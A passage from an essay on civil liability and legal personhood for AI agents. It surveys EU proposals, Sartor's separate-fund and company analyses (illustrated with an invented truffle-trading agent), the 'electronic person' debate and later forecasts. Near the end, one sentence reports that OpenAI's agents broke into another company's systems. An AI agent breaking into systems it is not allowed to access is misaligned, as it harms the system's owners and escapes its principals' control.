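A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the delicatessen. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have made it easier to link a defendant's carelessness to what an AI system did, but the Commission has withdrawn it. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, considered the original text worse than no legislation at all, as MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports. He wants strict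 liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator as the defendant. According to the law firm DDG, the operator would be whoever controls the system and profits from its use.

Bertolini's earlier study for the European Parliament (2020) put strict liability on the party best able to control and manage the risk. That resembles Sartor's cheapest-preventer test, but Bertolini would decide in advance who the defendant is, so the victim would know whom to sue, whereas Sartor's answer depends on what went wrong. But a grocery agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the delicatessen would again get nothing. Sartor also wrote a study for the Parliament in 2020, *New Aspects and Challenges in Consumer Protection*, but its part on liability is about online services and their users' unlawful content or behaviour.

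Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* that no single rule can work. They also reject separate rules for each kind of device, asking why a victim of a self-driving car should benefit from strict liability when a hospital patient does not. They propose three regimes for three kinds of risk.

The first applies when someone delegates decisions to an algorithm, as when a Hong Kong investor lost over $20 million in one day through trades made by a computer. The user or operator would be liable as a principal is for an agent, which is close to Sartor's rule.

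The second covers people and software that work together so closely that nobody can tell which of them made the mistake. Beckers and Teubner imagine journalists who analyse leaked documents with an algorithm and accuse an innocent company. Beckers and Teubner would hold the members of the whole network liable. If one newspaper employed the journalists and used the software, Sartor's rule could give the same result, because the newspaper would be liable for carelessness by either. The rule would be harder to apply to an international consortium of newspapers.

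The third regime covers algorithms that cause damage only in combination. In the American "flash crash" of 2010, a trader's false orders set off a collapse in share prices, but most of the damage seems to have come from similar trading programs reinforcing each other. Under Sartor's rule, the trader would be liable, having acted deliberately, but firms whose programs had each traded with due care would not. Beckers and Teubner would make the industry pay through a fund. The delicatessen could need such a fund too if ten thousand Dots responded to the same ham discount and together overloaded its website, though each sent a reasonable number of requests.

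## Whether AI systems should be legal persons

An industry fund is one way to find money when nobody was careless. Another is to let each agent own some, which normally means making it a legal person. Sartor considered this in 2009 and began by separating three abilities that are easy to confuse:

- having rights and duties of one's own
- creating rights and duties for oneself by acting intentionally
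- creating rights and duties for someone else by acting intentionally

Sartor uses "legal personality" to mean having rights and duties and being able to create them for oneself. Being a legal person doesn't entitle anyone to bind someone else, which usually requires the other's permission. The Dot in Bologna has its user's permission without being a legal person.

### An agent with its own money

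Sartor then imagines an agent that is a legal person. Its user gives it a sum of electronic money, held as a separate fund, and it buys and resells goods in its own name. The other traders don't know who is behind it, so they need to know how much is in the fund before they agree to a deal.

If the fund runs out, the user's liability for the remaining debt depends on how much independence the law has given the agent. Creditors might have to claim from the fund first and then find the user and claim the rest from her, or they might have no claim against her. Sartor reserves the term "full legal personality" for the second arrangement, in which the law completely separates the agent's assets from the user's.

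In an invented example, a merchant in Bologna gives an AI agent 10,000 euros to trade in truffles. The agent orders 25,000 euros' worth on credit from a seller in Alba, and the truffles spoil before the agent finds a buyer. The table shows who pays, assuming the merchant has enough money and has not abused the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Fund or company pays | Merchant pays | Seller loses |
|---|---|---|---|
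| The agent binds its user | Nothing (there is no separate fund) | 25,000 | Nothing |
| Separate fund, user liable for the rest | 10,000 | 15,000 | Nothing |
| Full personhood | 10,000 | Nothing more | 15,000 |
| Company with assets of 10,000 | 10,000 | Nothing more | 15,000 |

As Sartor says, full personhood would reassure users, but it worried him for three reasons. An agent has no fixed location, so the seller might not know where to sue. It can also disappear, split into parts or make copies of itself that nobody can tell apart. If five identical agents were trading truffles, it might be impossible to say which of them owed the money. Finally, the merchant who owns the agent could abuse the arrangement, for example by pretending to sell the agent something for 10,000 euros, pocketing the money and letting the agent go bankrupt.

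Sartor thought lawyers could solve some of these problems. An agent's legal address could be that of the bank holding its fund, its digital signature could show which acts were its own, and the law could impose special controls on agents with personhood. But he concluded that personhood did not seem "necessary or even opportune" at the time, because people could set up companies that traded through agents. A company has an address, it owes the debt whichever copy of the agent placed the order, and the law already has remedies against companies that don't pay.

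The company helps the truffle seller no more than full personhood would, unless it has more capital than the fund or a court holds the merchant liable for misusing the company. Its advantage is that lawyers know how to find, sue and wind up a company.

Sartor also suggested that an online marketplace could give agents rights and duties under its own rules. The state would not recognise these rights and duties, but a user whose agent broke the rules might have to pay a penalty under her contract with the marketplace.

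### The "electronic person"

In a non-binding resolution in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote in a call for signatures on the website of SIDO Lyon (2018) that she feared the Commission would take up the idea in its coming strategy on AI. According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), she wrote an open letter in March 2018 asking the Commission not to create such a status.

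*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that by mid-April more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed a letter against the European Parliament's proposal for robot personhood. The signatories called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought it could breach human rights. The proposal was about paying for damage, however, and the human rights objection would be more serious if personhood gave robots the rights of humans.

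The signatories, who later numbered 220 according to UP' Magazine, also argued that a robot can't be a person in the way a company is, because humans represent and direct a company. This fairly describes most companies, but it doesn't explain why a legislature couldn't appoint a human to represent a robot, as courts appoint guardians for children.

A more practical objection is that manufacturers and developers could use a robot's legal personhood to avoid liability. The 2024 draft of *AI as Legal Persons*, which Sartor co-wrote with Novelli and others, attributes this objection to Joanna Bryson and her co-authors. Courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable for its debts, but creditors can't count on this when the legal person is a new kind. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money. Its creditors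 sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the council.

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, answers that making an AI system liable doesn't have to release anyone else from liability. Tort law already allows several people to be liable for the same harm. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, both may have to pay. Under the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a non-binding set of model rules, a victim can often claim the full amount from any one of those responsible. A robot and its manufacturer could be liable together in the same way. Waltermann argues only that this is possible and doesn't say whether the law should make AI systems liable.

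Her answer works for only some of the arrangements in the table. If both the agent and the merchant owe the truffle seller the full price, he gets his 25,000 euros, and the fund helps him if the merchant goes bankrupt. But the merchant then loses the protection that made full personhood attractive to her. If she keeps that protection, the seller loses 15,000 euros and the objection stands.

The Commission did not take up the Parliament's idea, and the expert group it set up preferred to keep liability with people and companies. The EU could hardly have created electronic persons by itself anyway because, as Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor pointed out in a 2022 article, each member state decides who counts as a person under its own law.

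### From legal subject to legal person

In that article the three authors were more open to a legal status for AI than Sartor had been in 2009. They distinguish legal personhood, which humans and companies have, from legal subjectivity, which requires only one right or duty, or the possibility of acquiring one. Italian courts, for example, have held that an unborn child is a legal subject but not a person, so someone who injures it may owe damages. In many countries, unincorporated clubs and partnerships also have some rights without being persons.

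To explain what makes something a person, Novelli and colleagues ask what conditions trigger personhood, what legal effects follow, and what background reasons there are for connecting the two. For humans, the condition is simply being human, and one effect is being able to make contracts. The law states both. The background reasons come from outside the law and include the assumption that people can communicate, deliberate and act on their duties.

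They illustrate this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer. The Ruritanians play chess by the usual rules, but for them it is a religious ritual in which nobody wins or loses. Someone who knew only how the pieces move could not tell their chess from ours. Similarly, a lawyer who knows only the rules on personhood can't tell whether those rules ought to cover a new kind of entity, because that depends on what they are for.

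AI systems fit some of the background reasons for legal personhood but not others. They may be able to plan and negotiate, which supports letting them make contracts, but they may not be able to feel anything, which counts against protecting them. Roughly the reverse is true of animals. Because no single property settles the question, the authors would also weigh the practical advantages and disadvantages of personhood for each kind of system, since what suits an online trading agent may not suit a hospital robot.

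Sartor and his coauthors want legislators, not judges, to decide whether AI systems should be legal persons. Judges extend the law by analogy, and AI systems differ so much from humans and companies that the analogies would be unreliable. The decision also has political consequences, since it affects the role AI will play in society. In the meantime, the idea of legal subjectivity could help people agree on rules for particular systems even if they disagree about personhood.

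A legislature could proceed gradually. It might create a special status for systems that meet technical standards of transparency, explicability, safety and reliability, and reach a certain level of performance and autonomy. It could then cap the liability of their users and owners, and recognise contracts the systems make, although the users might still ultimately hold the resulting rights and duties.

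Suppose the law capped the truffle merchant's liability at 20,000 euros. She would pay 10,000 from the fund and 10,000 from her other money, and the seller would lose 5,000. If the cap were 10,000, she would risk only what she had given the agent. Novelli and colleagues say one might then conclude that the law is completing the transition to full personality, provided the limit covers both contracts and harm and applies only to users who commit no fraud and keep to the contract terms. This agrees with Sartor's 2009 view that full personality requires a complete separation of assets.

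The authors had become less confident that companies could serve this purpose. They mention several ways of using company law, such as a German company without members, or the Italian rules that let a company set aside assets for a particular business. But they expect the number of autonomous systems to grow, and think a company for each one might be costly and inefficient, and in some cases lead to high taxes.

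Sartor's earlier proposal did not require a company for each agent, so this is less of a reversal than it seems. If the merchant owned one company with twenty agents, she would have only one set of accounts to file, but the truffle debt could use up money needed for the other nineteen. The case for personhood over companies then depends largely on whether personhood would be a cheaper way than separate companies to give each agent its own fund. A new kind of legal person would also need registers, audits and bankruptcy rules, and the article doesn't estimate what these would cost.

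### Alternatives to full personhood

Others have looked for a status that would solve the practical problems without making AI systems persons. Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher whom Novelli and colleagues list among the critics of broad personhood, distinguishes legal persons from agents that the law recognises in business. His historical example is the Roman slave, who was legally a thing that the master could sell but could still trade with assets the master provided, called the *peculium*. The slave's creditors could generally recover no more than the value of the *peculium* from the master.

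The Roman example also counts against the 2022 test. Masters risked little more than the assets they had committed. Under the test, that limit should mark the transition to personhood, yet their slaves did not become persons. Limiting a user's liability may therefore be either an alternative to personhood or a step towards it, and the truffle seller loses 15,000 euros in both cases.

Teubner proposes partial legal capacity for software agents to close a gap in German contract law, which Waltermann describes. A software agent has no legal capacity to act, so it can't be liable when it causes a breach of contract. If its operator can show that he did nothing wrong himself, the other party bears the loss. Teubner would recognise the agent as capable of acting for its user, so that the user answers for its failures, but would not make it a full person with its own assets. In practice this is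 close to Sartor's position in 2009, except that Sartor thought an agent could act for its user without any legal status, while Teubner regards the ability to do so as a limited legal status.

Bertolini takes what he calls a functional approach. He regards robots as products and sees nothing in their nature that requires the law to treat them as persons. But he accepts that lawmakers could one day give a certain kind of robot a status like a company's if this solved a practical problem, such as when so many firms contribute to a service that a victim can't tell whom to sue. Like a company's, this status would exist to benefit humans. The 2024 draft questions the comparison because companies help people invest in a common business, whereas the people involved with an AI system often have no common purpose.

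Diana Mocanu thinks that personhood comes in degrees and that the law could give different kinds of AI system more or fewer rights and duties. According to *Legal Personhood for Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she endorses the 2022 framework with some clarifications. Novelli and colleagues suggest basing the degrees on risk, so that a virtual assistant doing routine jobs might have more legal autonomy than a system that could do serious damage. This is cautious, but if the aim is to close the accountability gap, it would give the most autonomy to the systems where it is least needed, because an assistant that can do little harm will seldom leave a victim with a large unpaid claim.

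### The forecast of a quiet debate

In the 2024 draft, Novelli and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two meanings of "person". On what they call the singularist view, anything that has, or could have, a single right or duty is a person. This is the same as "legal subjectivity" in the 2022 article. A law protecting trees for their own sake would then make trees persons, though few people believe they are. On the cluster view, a person has a large set of rights, duties and powers, and the standard example is an adult human. Children and companies are also persons, though they lack parts of the set. A singularist and a cluster theorist could therefore agree about every right an agent has and still disagree about whether it is a person.

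The choice also affects which comparisons people make. Singularists ask whether an AI system is enough like an animal, for example in being able to suffer, to deserve a particular protection. Cluster theorists ask whether it should have most of the rights that a child or a company has. Treating it like a child would protect it but not let it make contracts alone, whereas treating it like a company would let it make contracts and sue but give it little protection. According to the draft, writers tend to discuss the larger set of rights when they are optimistic about AI, and single rights when they are not.

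They expected the EU policy debate on personhood to remain largely inactive in the coming years because EU law had come to treat AI as a product, through the AI Act, the new Product Liability Directive and the proposed AI Liability Directive. They also cited an "apparent lack of major technological shifts in the near term".

They did not expect courts to grant AI systems personhood either. They cite Nadia Banteka's study of American cases, in which the most common condition for treating an artificial entity as a person was support from a statute (45%). The next most common was the ability to sue and be sued (15%), although this is circular, because an entity can usually sue only if it is already a person. They think AI systems might first have to exercise rights and fill social roles in practice for a long time, as corporations did.

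Novelli and colleagues give more weight to this kind of participation in the version with Teubner, and acknowledge that some authors think courts could make AI systems persons without new legislation. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Law and Society* in 2025, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor describe a debate that stays stable for a while and then shifts quickly when several influences coincide. They add AI's physical embodiment and commercial reach to the technological influences, and refer to "conditional pathways rather than deterministic trajectories".

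The draft was wrong about how soon AI agents would act in the real world. It described agents that act on their users' preferences as a development for the next 5 to 20 years, and mentioned them mainly in simulated environments. Two years later, Dots and Muse were shopping with real money, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

The forecast about policy has proved more accurate. The European proposals of 2025 and 2026 still treat AI systems as tools. But without the AI Liability Directive, one of the three laws that the draft relied on, some victims still have the problem that electronic personhood was supposed to solve. In the United States, some opponents of AI personhood are already preparing for the idea to return. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), from the American think tank IFS, proposes measures that legislatures and courts could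 take against attempts to make AI systems legal persons, and recommends treating AI as a tool.

When a shopping agent such as a Dot buys olive oil, it uses its user's account and money, so the supermarket can bill the user as it would any other customer. Such agents now take part in commerce every day, but probably not in the way that Sartor and his co-authors had in mind.
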